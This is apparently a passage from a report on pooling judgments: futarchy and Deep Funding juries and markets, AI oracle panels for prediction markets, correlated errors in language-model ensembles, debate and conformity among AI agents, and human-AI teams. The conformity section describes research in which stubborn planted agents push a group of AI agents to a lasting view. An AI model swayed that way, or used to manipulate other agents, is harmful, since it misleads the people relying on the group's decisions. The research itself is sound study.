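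The measure was a poor guide to what the grants achieved. If users have deposited 1,000 coins and the price of a coin rises from 2,000 to 2,500 dollars, their total value rises by half a million dollars with no new deposits. Some projects were also in several incentive programmes at once. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that, after accounting for earlier deposits, the projects' existing trends seemed to drive their growth. The market may therefore have picked projects that were about to grow anyway. It would need two prices for each project, one with the grant and one without, to find where a grant does the most good.

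A commenter writing from the council's side added that the council was a poor comparison for the market because it had received little more than a list of names and some members had left voting slots blank. Optimism replied that it had advised the council to review the projects as it normally would. The commenter suggested comparing the market with a random selection instead.

### Distilled human judgement

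Futarchy needs an outcome that someone can measure. No later event will show how much each of 45 programs has contributed to Ethereum, so Buterin proposed a variant called distilled human judgement for such questions. A jury answers a small random sample of the questions, competitors answer all of them, and a fixed rule finds the weighted mix of the competitors' answers that best fits the jury's.

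Suppose each competitor submits a list of weights that add up to one, giving each project's share of the money. If the jury says that project B deserves *c* times as much as project A, a list with weights w_A and w_B gets the penalty

(log(w_B / w_A) − log c)²

The rule adds up these penalties over all the jury's comparisons, and the lowest total wins. Because of the logarithm, a ratio that is double what it should be gets the same penalty as one that is half what it should be.

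Say the jury decides that B deserves 4 times as much as A. One list gives B twice as much as A, so its weights are 1/3 and 2/3. Another gives B 8 times as much, so its weights are 1/9 and 8/9. With natural logarithms, both have a penalty of 0.48. A mix with 40 percent of the first list and 60 percent of the second gives

A: 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 1/9 = 0.2

B: 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 8/9 = 0.8

B now gets exactly 4 times as much as A, and the penalty is zero. Even an equal mix, with a ratio of 3.5, has a penalty of only 0.02.

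As with averaged ridership estimates, the mix beats both lists only because they err in opposite directions. Fitting one judgment perfectly is also no evidence that the mix will fit the next, so the rule has to test it on jury answers that were not used to choose the mix.

### What the Deep Funding rounds found

Buterin put up 200,000 dollars in prizes for the first large trial, Deep Funding. The project aimed to set weights for about 30 pieces of software that Ethereum directly depends on and about 5,000 that those depend on (*deepfunding jury analysis*, 2025), which is more than any jury could compare.

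The first round to reach a result, in late 2025, was smaller. Experts made about 700 comparisons between 45 repositories, the online folders that hold a project's code. Contestants submitted 30 lists of weights, and the organisers divided the money according to the winning list, as they report in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. The original plan was to use the jury's answers to combine proposals as well as rank them. Because the organisers used only the winning list, the round did not show whether a combination would have beaten it.

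Entrants' own reports offer weak evidence that mixing helps. Gasquez, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, tried four late adjustments to his weights, and the only one that helped was averaging the logarithms of two or more lists. But he combined his own lists, not those of rivals. A 2026 entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* blended eight public signals and cut the error by 12 percent compared with using the project's published starting weights alone. That entrant fitted and scored the blend on the same 162 jury comparisons, which makes the improvement look larger than it is.

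AI models did well at predicting the jury. Gasquez had nine language models make 612 comparisons, and the resulting weights held first place on the public leaderboard for most of the contest without using any jury data. But he also found that fitting weights to the published jury answers, with no AI, would have reached the top three. The jury's hundreds of comparisons were nearly enough to set the weights for the 45 repositories without AI competitors. The case for AI competitors is stronger with thousands of items, which this round did not test.

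A model could also rank high on the public leaderboard and still do badly on the final, hidden answers. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, duemelin calls overfitting the biggest risk in such a contest. An overfitted model learns the quirks of the published answers and then fails on new ones. Another entrant in the same discussion, kwachunling, had a neural network in the provisional top ten that earned no points on the hidden answers.

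### How reliable the jury was

Jurors can value things that a formula misses. One 2026 entrant ranked repositories by how much other software depends on them and found a slightly negative correlation with the jury's weights. The jury gave its highest ratings to specifications and to the programs that run Ethereum, though little other code depends on them.

But jurors often disagreed. *deepfunding jury analysis* covers 611 judgments by 51 jurors. When two jurors compared the same pair of major Ethereum projects, they chose the same one 63 percent of the time. They agreed 89 percent of the time on the more varied general software further down the chain. If one answer is right and jurors err independently, two jurors who are each right with probability *p* agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This implies that a juror is right about 75 percent of the time on the similar projects and 94 percent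 on the varied ones. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 60 and 28 pairs, respectively, and a shared bias would raise agreement without making jurors more accurate.

The analysis also concludes that thinking for longer did not improve decisions. But it estimated thinking time from the gaps between votes and had no independent measure of a good decision, so it mainly shows that slower jurors seldom reached very different answers.

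Jurors were worse at saying how much better one project was than another. Allan Niemerg, who built a new app for the jury, describes the problem in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. The jurors' median answer was that one project deserved 5 times as much as the other, but the weights that best fitted all the answers implied a median of only 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Solidity's share of the funding then came out at about 25 percent, a consequence the juror had no way to see.

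The squared penalty gives such answers a lot of influence. If the fitted ratio is 1.8, an answer of 5 adds a penalty of about 1, and an answer of 999 adds about 40. Gasquez removed one juror at a time from 407 published comparisons and recalculated the weights. Removing one juror, who had made just 17 comparisons, changed the weights by 34 percent on average. Removing any other juror changed them by no more than 6 percent.

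The organisers turned to a Huber penalty, which grows more slowly once an error is large. This limits the influence of extreme answers, but the choice of formula still affects the weights. In his notes on *Deep Funding*, Gasquez reports that the pilot's Huber formula gave 30 percent of the total weight to the repository for Ethereum's improvement proposals, a share jurors found unreasonable. When duemelin fitted weights with the squared penalty, using only the published comparisons, the same repository got 17 percent. *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals* suggests relying on simpler judgments, because people find it easier to say they prefer A to B than to give each a percentage.

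The scoring rule also changed. In 2026, entrants including Limonada (*Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*) competed to minimise the sum of the absolute differences between their weights and the jury's. Giving a tiny project 0.2 percent instead of 0.1 percent barely worsens this score, although it doubles the project's money. Competitors therefore have reason to concentrate on the largest projects.

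Niemerg's app gave jurors more help, including AI-written summaries of each project and an AI's suggested answer to each comparison. Jurors liked the summaries. But the suggested answers were based on weights Gasquez had produced, and Niemerg told the model to depart from those weights less than 10 percent of the time. If jurors rely on the suggestions, any competitor whose weights resemble Gasquez's will look more accurate, and the jury will be a weaker check on the AIs it is meant to steer.

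Jurors were also hard to find. The app's launch drew wide attention, including a repost from Buterin, but only about 20 people completed the process. Most of the good data came from personal requests and from sessions in which an organiser sat down with a programmer. *Lessons from Building Verdict* recommends making a project's funding conditional on someone from that project serving on the jury. This would bring in people who know the software, but they would be judging their competitors.

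### From contests to markets

In a prize contest, a contestant can enter many different lists, perhaps under several names, and collect a prize for whichever fits. A market can reduce this problem. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta propose in *Deep Funding* that competitors instead bet on the weight a jury would give each project if it judged that project. Placing many conflicting bets would then cost money, and a trader who knows about only a few projects could bet on just those.

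Yeung and colleagues also address the problem of conditional prices. If the jury picks projects at random, being picked carries no information about a project's value, so the expected score of a judged project equals the score the jury would give any similar project. Traders have to study every project because they don't know which ones the jury will pick. But the same proposal also has the jury examine projects whose prices are volatile, or for which someone pays for a review. These choices are not random, so they bring back the bias in conditional prices.

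Kleros, a company that runs a blockchain-based arbitration service, tested a market of this kind in 2026 with its technology chief, Clément Lesaege, as the only judge. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* reports that 113 people traded real money on how he would rate 16 films from 0 to 100. He then watched the three films with the highest predicted ratings, one picked at random and one he chose himself. The market overrated the top three by 37 to 47 points and the random film by 17. Larger errors for the top films would be expected if the highest prices were partly mistakes, though Lesaege also suggested that his scores were low because he mostly rates films he likes.

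The market's average error was 32 points. ChatGPT's was 42 with only public information, but 19 when it could draw on Lesaege's own preferences and rating history. Five films are too few to show which method is better, but the results suggest that a single AI with private information about the judge can beat a market that lacks it, and that opening a market to everyone doesn't help much if only one person has the useful data.

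### Thin markets and manipulation

Deep Funding used a market to set the weights in its 2026 round, which had 350,000 dollars to divide among 98 repositories and the software they depend on. A repository with a weight of 10 percent is allotted 35,000 dollars. If the market sets the share of its value that comes from its own work at 80 percent, it keeps 28,000 dollars and passes the other 7,000 to its dependencies.

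When the organisers published a progress report, model builders had placed only about $1,500 in trades. The winning model from 2025 had set the starting prices and chosen most of the new repositories allowed into the round. If few people trade, the final weights stay close to that model's, and the plural system comes close to having a single governor.

*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* also describes the difficulty of choosing how much liquidity to provide. Liquidity is the money that organisers put into a market so that traders always have someone to trade with. Trades hardly move prices when there is too much of it, and prices swing wildly when there is too little. The organisers put about 44,000 dollars into the 2025 market and got back about 38,000. They regard the loss of about 6,000 dollars as the price of the information.

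They argue that honest traders profit from manipulation, because a project that bids up its own weight will lose money when the jury disagrees. That is true, but the loss may be smaller than what the project gains from the extra weight. Suppose a project worth 1 percent pushes its weight to 2 percent by buying 50,000 shares at an average of 1.5 cents, which brings it an extra 3,500 dollars. If the jury's verdict later makes the shares worth 1 cent each, the project loses 250 dollars on them and is still 3,250 dollars ahead. Other traders would have to sell it about 700,000 shares at the same average price before the scheme became unprofitable. Gasquez warns in his notes that such buying could come at the last minute, when nobody has time to respond.

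Forecasts can also help expose manipulation. The *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* describes a 2025 contest to predict how another funding round would divide $1.5 million. The best of 11 models had an error of 0.016, against roughly 0.04 for random guesses. A project that receives far more than the models predicted may have used fake supporters or simply become popular. The retrospective suggests that organisers who suspect an attack could pay out according to the model's list, but notes that they might then choose whichever list favours their associates.

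### Settling disputed outcomes

Someone has to decide the outcome of each prediction market, and whoever decides has power over every trader. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, describes two existing methods. The exchange Kalshi has its own staff check outcomes against sources named in advance, and a committee handles ambiguous cases. UMA, a system used by the exchange Polymarket, lets anyone who puts down a deposit propose an answer. The answer stands unless someone challenges it within a set period, which ranges from two hours to two days. Holders of UMA's tokens vote on challenges, which arise in about 1.5 percent of cases, and those who vote for the wrong answer lose money.

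Kota tested whether several AI models could do this job better than one. GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B received the same search results for 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. DeepSeek, the best single model, agreed with Kalshi on 82.42 percent of them. A vote that gave more weight to confident answers agreed on 83.43 percent, or about 12 more questions. The vote passed the best-member test only narrowly because the models' errors were correlated, at between 0.53 and 0.69. By the formula for effective votes, three models with errors this correlated count as at most about one and a half independent votes.

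When the models read one another's reasoning and could revise their answers, accuracy fell to about 76 percent, lower than any of the three achieved alone. Kota attributes this to confident models persuading others to give up correct answers.

Disagreement among the models was more useful as a warning that an answer might be wrong. On 47 percent of the questions, all three models gave the same answer with high confidence, and 97.87 percent of those answers were correct. On the remaining questions, the overall figures imply that the weighted vote was right only about 71 percent of the time. Kota proposes settling the first group automatically and sending the rest to people. That would have let about 12 wrong answers through without human review. Stronger models would probably leave fewer questions for people.

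Deep Funding's markets settle according to the jury's opinions, so the dispute is over which opinions count. In the 2026 round, a three-person committee accepts jurors' comparisons only if it finds their reasons convincing. All three members also help run the round, and two come from a guild whose projects are competing for the money. The organisers call the committee a stopgap and acknowledge that it holds significant power.

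## Tests of panels and teams made only of AI models

When Kota's three models voted on how to settle prediction markets, the vote beat the best of the three by about one percentage point. In most larger tests, the panel has done worse than its best member. For *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5 percent and the weakest model, Command R, 57.7 percent. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent, about ten points above the average model but below Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2.

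If the models had made independent errors at their average accuracy of 75 percent, Condorcet's formula predicts that the majority would have been right about 98 percent of the time. But models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Manrique and colleagues blame these shared errors for the vote's poor result. The models' unequal strength must have contributed too, since Command R's vote counted as much as Gemini's. A vote among the four strongest models would have helped separate the two causes.

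At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but this is weak evidence that a better rule for combining the answers could make the panel much more accurate. Fifteen people choosing at random among four options would include a correct answer on 98.7 percent of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The researchers therefore go too far in taking the figure to mean that the group "knows" the answer and that voting fails to recover it.

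### How alike the errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors on a much larger scale. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random choice among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

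Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so random choice is a low baseline, and the few questions that a strong model misses may be the ones with the most tempting wrong answers. Whatever the cause, the panel still votes for the wrong answer.

Shared judgments also matter when many institutions each use their own AI. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. Some agreement was reasonable, because all the firms were filling the same job. But an applicant whom one model underrates has less chance with the other firms than if the models judged independently.

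*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven families (a family is one developer's line of models) read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli marked each verdict 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then correlated these marks for all 36 pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.39, which the formula for effective votes converts to 2.18 votes for the panel of nine.

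Kohli then simulated nine models that made each kind of mistake as often as the real ones did on easy, medium and hard items, but independently of one another. The table compares this simulation with the real panel and its best member on four tests.

| Test | Real panel | Best single model | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
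| Choosing the likelier of two explanations | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot replies | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the first set, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9 percent of the time. Giving more accurate models more weight raised the panel's score only from 72.0 to 72.2 percent, as expected given that all nine had error rates between 28 and 36 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94.

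Kohli estimates that panels of people contain between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. The comparison with models is biased towards people, because Kohli drew their answers at random from the same pool of 100 whose majority defined the right answer. A mistake made by most of the pool would therefore have counted as correct. If all nine models read an ambiguous sentence in a defensible but unusual way, Kohli counted nine errors.

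Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether picking models from different developers reduces shared errors. They studied 15 open-weight models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with a second type of probe it rose slightly.

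The arithmetic explains why. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims, both will accept the same false claim 9.8 percent of the time when the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and 8.2 percent of the time when it is 0.26. If each model accepted only 10 percent of false claims and the correlation stayed at 0.36, the joint figure would fall to 4.2 percent. A city that wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes should therefore give the checker's accuracy priority over whether it comes from a different company.

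### When one mistake is worse than the other

A majority vote treats wrongly approving a bridge design and wrongly rejecting one as equally bad. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) asked how many approvals a panel should require when one mistake is worse than the other. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers that might be popular misconceptions.

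Their analysis allows models' errors to be more correlated on bad cases than on good ones, or the reverse. Suppose five models each approve 80 percent of good designs and 20 percent of bad ones. If they err independently, all five approve 33 percent of the good designs and only 0.03 percent of the bad ones, so unanimous approval is excellent evidence that a design is good. If errors on good designs stay independent but every bad design approved by one model is approved by all five, then all five approve 20 percent of the bad designs, and unanimous approval is very weak evidence. A four-to-one vote would be far better evidence, because the models would split only on good designs.

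Li and Hai chose thresholds on half of the items and tested them on the other half, using a score that rises with the seriousness of the mistakes. Majority voting scored 60.25. Thresholds that accounted for the seriousness of each kind of mistake but assumed independent errors scored 52.50, and also accounting for shared errors lowered the score to 50.77. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from deciding which mistake is worse, a value judgment the city has to make itself. The test compared voting rules and does not establish that any of the panels beat its best member.

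The votes also confirm that asking one model several times adds very little. Repeated answers from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00 on the study's scale, compared with about 0.6 for open-weight models from different families.

### Where mixed panels won

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models. On average, a trio's majority vote scored 10 points below its best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones. Chen then restricted the pool to six models of similar accuracy and compared three different models with three answers from the best one. The different models scored higher in all 60 ways of splitting the data, by an average of 2.7 points. Extra attempts do not explain the gain, because both sides gave the same number of answers. On a set of maths problems where the models' errors were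 more correlated, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

Combining models of similar strength does not always beat the best one. Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five small models from different developers on two kinds of task. On questions with one right answer, mostly in maths and science, the models' vote scored 2.5 points below the strongest member. On rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, their pooled estimate clearly beat the best model's, and was off by a factor of about 28 on average, against 63. About a quarter of the reference answers look implausible, which inflates both figures. Unlike an average, a vote can only pick an answer that some model has already given.

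A stronger team did no better on the questions with one right answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič used half of the questions to choose the best five of eight models, then scored the team on the rest. The team got 83.2 percent right, while its strongest member got 86.8 percent.

Training for the task may also help. Elgabry and Hamdi (2025), in *Confidence-Credibility Aware Weighted Ensembles of Small LLMs Outperform Large LLMs*, trained five small models to recognise emotions in tweets and weighted each model's vote by its past record and its confidence. The panel scored 93.5 out of 100, and the best of five larger models scored 93.2 after lighter training. Elgabry and Hamdi do not give their own members' scores, so the panel cannot be compared with its best member. They cite an earlier jury of similar models, built by Bárcena Ruiz and Gil Herrera, which scored 93.7 on the same data when its best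 member scored 92.9. That jury's members scored within four points of one another.

*Collective Intelligence with Foundation Models* (De Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) tested the most elaborate of the successful teams. Three models drafted solutions to problems in science, maths and economics, a fourth criticised and revised the drafts, and a fifth merged them into one answer. The researchers also ran versions in which one model, Llama-3.3-70B, filled every role.

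| Set-up | Overall score | Score for reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| One Llama solver, with Llama as critic and editor | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Three Llama solvers, with Llama as critic and editor | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Three different solvers, with a different critic and editor | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Most of the gain in the overall score came from critique and merging. Llama gained 0.08 by criticising and editing its own work, and using a mixed team added only another 0.02 or 0.03. De Curtò and de Zarzà put more weight on the score for steps, where the mixed team was far ahead. But their scores measure how closely the wording and numbers match a reference solution, and steps are identified by markers such as "Step 1". An editor that lays out its answer like the reference could therefore score well without reasoning better. The mixed team also beat each of its three solvers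 working alone, but the researchers did not test the critic, DeepSeek-R1, or the editor, GPT-OSS-120B, alone, and either might have been the best member.

Another way to use several models is to send each question to the one most likely to answer it correctly. Chen found that perfect choices would have added 4.4 points to the best model's score on an easier set of questions, but a program trained to choose models added only half a point. When Chen asked GPT-5 mini to choose, it picked the same top model every time.

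### Debate and larger teams

In multi-agent debate, models answer a question, read one another's answers and may then revise their own. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 small open-weight models in three-round debates, each among up to 30 copies of the same model. With five copies, average accuracy on school maths problems rose from 34.1 percent in the first round to 61.9 percent in the third. Team size hardly affected the gain, which was 26.5 points for teams of two and 26.6 for teams of 30.

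Even the one peer may have been unnecessary. The models had to state their first answer before explaining it, so the later rounds were their first chance to reason before answering. A single copy allowed to write five times the usual amount of text gained 12.4 points without debate. Two models that always reason before they answer gained only 3.2 and 6.7 points from debating in teams of five, averaged over five tests, although they also had less room to improve. The single copy and the team were still not fully matched in computation, because five copies answering three times produce 15 answers, and no model could revise its own answer without seeing a peer's. Until someone tests that kind of revision, the extra time to think explains the gain at least as well as the exchange of arguments does.

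Third-round accuracy on the school maths problems fell by a point as teams grew from five copies to 30, perhaps because several copies made the same wrong calculation and the others adopted it. Debate did not improve rough numerical estimates at any team size. An estimate of how much coffee people drink at a conference gives a peer much less to check than the steps of a maths solution. Kota's models likewise lost accuracy when they read one another's reasoning about prediction markets.

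Agents can also divide up a long task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team, whose agents work independently, under a coordinator, as equals, or in a hybrid of these. It tests 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and holds tools, instructions and computing budget constant. Teams did well when their way of coordinating suited the task, but a poor match lowered performance. All five designs produced better results with more capable models.

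A team seems suited to reading 500 funding applications for a city, because each can be read separately. It seems less suited to writing a single budget, because every grant changes how much money is left for the others.

Larger teams also take more computing to run. In tests of agents that build web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that the amount of text processed per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams. This measures computing use rather than the quality of the application, so a team of eight may not build the best one.

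### Conformity

A group of agents can also settle on a view that its members would not choose by themselves. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) put 50 copies of a model in a group and gave each copy one of two opposing opinions. They then picked one agent at a time, told it every other agent's opinion and asked which of the two it supported. They did this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

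Nearly all the results fit one formula. Let *m* be the share of the group holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and *h* measures the agent's own leaning towards the first opinion.

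Suppose β is 2 and the leaning *h* is 0.2. An agent that sees an evenly split group picks the first opinion 69 percent of the time. If 90 percent of the group holds the second opinion, the agent picks the first only 8 percent of the time. A group that starts at that point settles with about 94 percent of its members holding the second opinion, although each would usually reject it in an evenly split group. If *h* is slightly higher, at 0.3, an agent picks the first opinion 77 percent of the time in an even split, and the group moves to the first opinion from any starting point.

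Real models showed both patterns. Groups of Gemma 3 27B copies that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards the first. When 90 percent of the copies started with the second, nearly every group stayed with it. Whatever the starting split, Gemma groups returned to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", and groups of Llama 3.1 8B copies returned to "gender self-identification". De Marzo and colleagues estimated that a group could get stuck on the view opposed to its own leaning for over 60 percent of opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60 percent with Gemini and 30 percent with ChatGPT.

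An attacker could exploit this. De Marzo and colleagues took a group of 50 agents and added 35 that never changed their minds. After the 35 were removed, the group kept the opinion they had pushed. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The researchers write of "small numbers" of hostile agents, but 35 against 50 is a large minority, though copies of a model are easy to add.

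The agents in this experiment saw one another's positions but not the reasons for them, and they had no memory, so real discussions may go differently. "Misaligned" here means contrary to the model's own leaning, not necessarily worse. The paper also cites earlier work in which interaction amplified, suppressed or reversed agents' individual biases. A city could prevent this kind of conformity by collecting every model's answer before any model sees the others' answers.

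### Decisions without an answer key

Apart from the work on conformity, nearly all these tests depend on known correct answers. A city seldom has these for its decisions, and never has them for questions of value. If it builds a bus line instead of cycle lanes, it can count the bus riders, but it will never learn how many people would have used the lanes.

Multiple-choice tests also make the work look easier than it is, since most questions that reach a city council come without answer options. Manrique and colleagues had the same 15 models answer 737 legal questions in their own words, and no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. When Chen repeated 79 science questions without the answer options, average accuracy fell from 66 to 51 percent. The share of questions that every model missed, which voting cannot correct, rose from about zero to 12.7 percent.

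Without an answer key, it is also harder to know which model is best. On Colombian law, an exam would have been a good guide, because the models' ranking on multiple-choice questions closely matched their ranking on written answers. In Kohli's tests, however, the best judge was Qwen3-32B on the first set of sentence pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. A city that picked one of the 15 legal models at random could expect 75 percent accuracy, nine points less than the vote.

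Having another AI mark the answers does not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates weaker models because it marks the errors it shares with them as correct. It also underrates stronger models because it marks their correct answers wrong when it is mistaken itself.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that needs no answer key. The city asks each model, separately, whether the bus line will carry at least 1,000 riders a day and whether it will carry fewer than 1,000. A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself, and if two models both do so, they must share an error. In their tests, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could prove that at least 11 percent were false. The check misses errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Better-trained models contradict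 themselves less often, so the check finds fewer of their remaining errors.

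## Experiments that combine people with AI on questions with known answers

Most cities would probably start by having their officials work with an AI, rather than by letting a panel of models decide. Vaccaro and colleagues pool experiments on such combinations in a meta-analysis whose October 2026 edition covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. In each experiment, people did a task alone and with generative AI. They did better with AI, by an average effect size of 0.53. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35.

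An effect size is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. Suppose officials who forecast bus ridership score 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If using AI had an effect of 0.53, their average would rise to 65.3, and the typical official with AI would beat about 70 percent of officials without it. If the AI alone averaged 68.8, officials with AI would score 0.35 standard deviations below it. On average, then, people with AI do better than people alone, which is augmentation, but they do not do better than the AI alone, which synergy would require.

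There is much less evidence on synergy than on augmentation. Only 54 of the 451 experiments, which gave 171 results, could test for synergy, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. The test is also slightly harsh, since it compares the combination with whichever of the person or the AI turned out to do better alone.

The synergy results vary greatly between experiments, and about 94 percent of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular city office. Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. For augmentation, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

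AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. A second agent, built on a different company's model, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 percent of the first screening decisions and 83 percent of the final ones, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues checked equally small samples themselves. They accept that models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so the agents' agreement is only modestly reassuring. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so by the time it appeared, many of the AIs in it were old.

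### Which party is stronger

The 2024 edition covered 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older, non-generative AI. It found the same pattern, with combinations of people and AI doing better than people alone by 0.64 but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combinations beat people alone by 0.46 when people were stronger than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

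The 2026 edition reports that AI improved people's performance by a wide margin when it was stronger than they were, but not when they were stronger. This finding is compatible with the previous one, though it appears opposite, because the two use different baselines. A weak official can gain a lot from a strong AI and still do worse than the AI alone. But if an official is right 80 percent of the time, the AI 70 percent and the two together 83 percent, the combination beats both even though the official gains only 3 points.

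A likely reason is that the person usually makes the final decision. Someone who is good at the task loses little by keeping their own answer by default, and can still benefit from an occasional good suggestion. Someone who is worse at it has to defer to the AI most of the time to match its accuracy, and people seldom defer that often. If this is right, the typical single-advisor arrangement becomes less accurate relative to the AI alone as models improve, even while it continues to improve the officials' answers.

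Combinations also showed more augmentation and synergy when people and AI handled different parts of a task. AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these links as leads for future experiments, because the features overlap and they tested many of them without correcting for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce a link at least as strong as the one between division of labour and synergy in about one in 32 such tests.

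### Why advice goes wrong

People who receive advice have to judge whether it is right, and they sometimes reject good advice or accept bad advice. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 alone had a diagnostic score of 92 percent. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, only slightly above the 74 percent for physicians without it.

In another experiment, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. Experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell. Telling people to trust the AI more would improve results in the first experiment but worsen them in this one, so people need to get better at recognizing which advice is wrong.

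There is also weak evidence that relying on good advice erodes judgement. After several clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before. But the study was not randomised and included only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths they were likely to have.

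### The hybrid confirmation tree

A city can avoid these problems by not showing people the AI's answer before they give their own. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a simple procedure for questions with two possible answers:

1. A person and an AI answer separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers, and that answer is final.

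The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person votes only when the first person and the AI disagree. The final answer is always one that at least one person chose.

If each person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *m* and all errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

pm + p²(1 − m) + (1 − p)mp

In the first term, the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong but both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, but the AI and the second person are right.

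Suppose people are right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent. The tree is then right 82.6 percent of the time, which beats both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people, which is right 78.4 percent of the time. The tree needs an average of 1.38 people per question, compared with 2.42 for the majority vote, even if the third person votes only to break ties.

With independent errors, the tree beats three people whenever the AI is more accurate than a person, because it simply puts the AI in one person's place. Beating the AI is harder. The tree departs from the AI's answer only when both people oppose it, so it gains only if two such people are more likely to be right than the AI is. That requires

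(p/(1 − p))² > m/(1 − m)

If two people who are each right 70 percent of the time vote with an AI, and their errors are independent, the majority is more accurate than the AI alone only when the AI is right less than 84.5 percent of the time. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, the majority would be right only 88.9 percent of the time, because the two people would too often overrule a correct answer. Weighting each vote by the voter's log-odds of being right would prevent this, because two such people could never outvote the AI.

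Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing sets of human and AI judgments. Two were about skin cancer, two about geopolitical forecasts, one about deepfake videos and one about whether people accused of crimes would be rearrested. The tree beat a majority vote of three people in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments. It also beat majority votes of 15 people.

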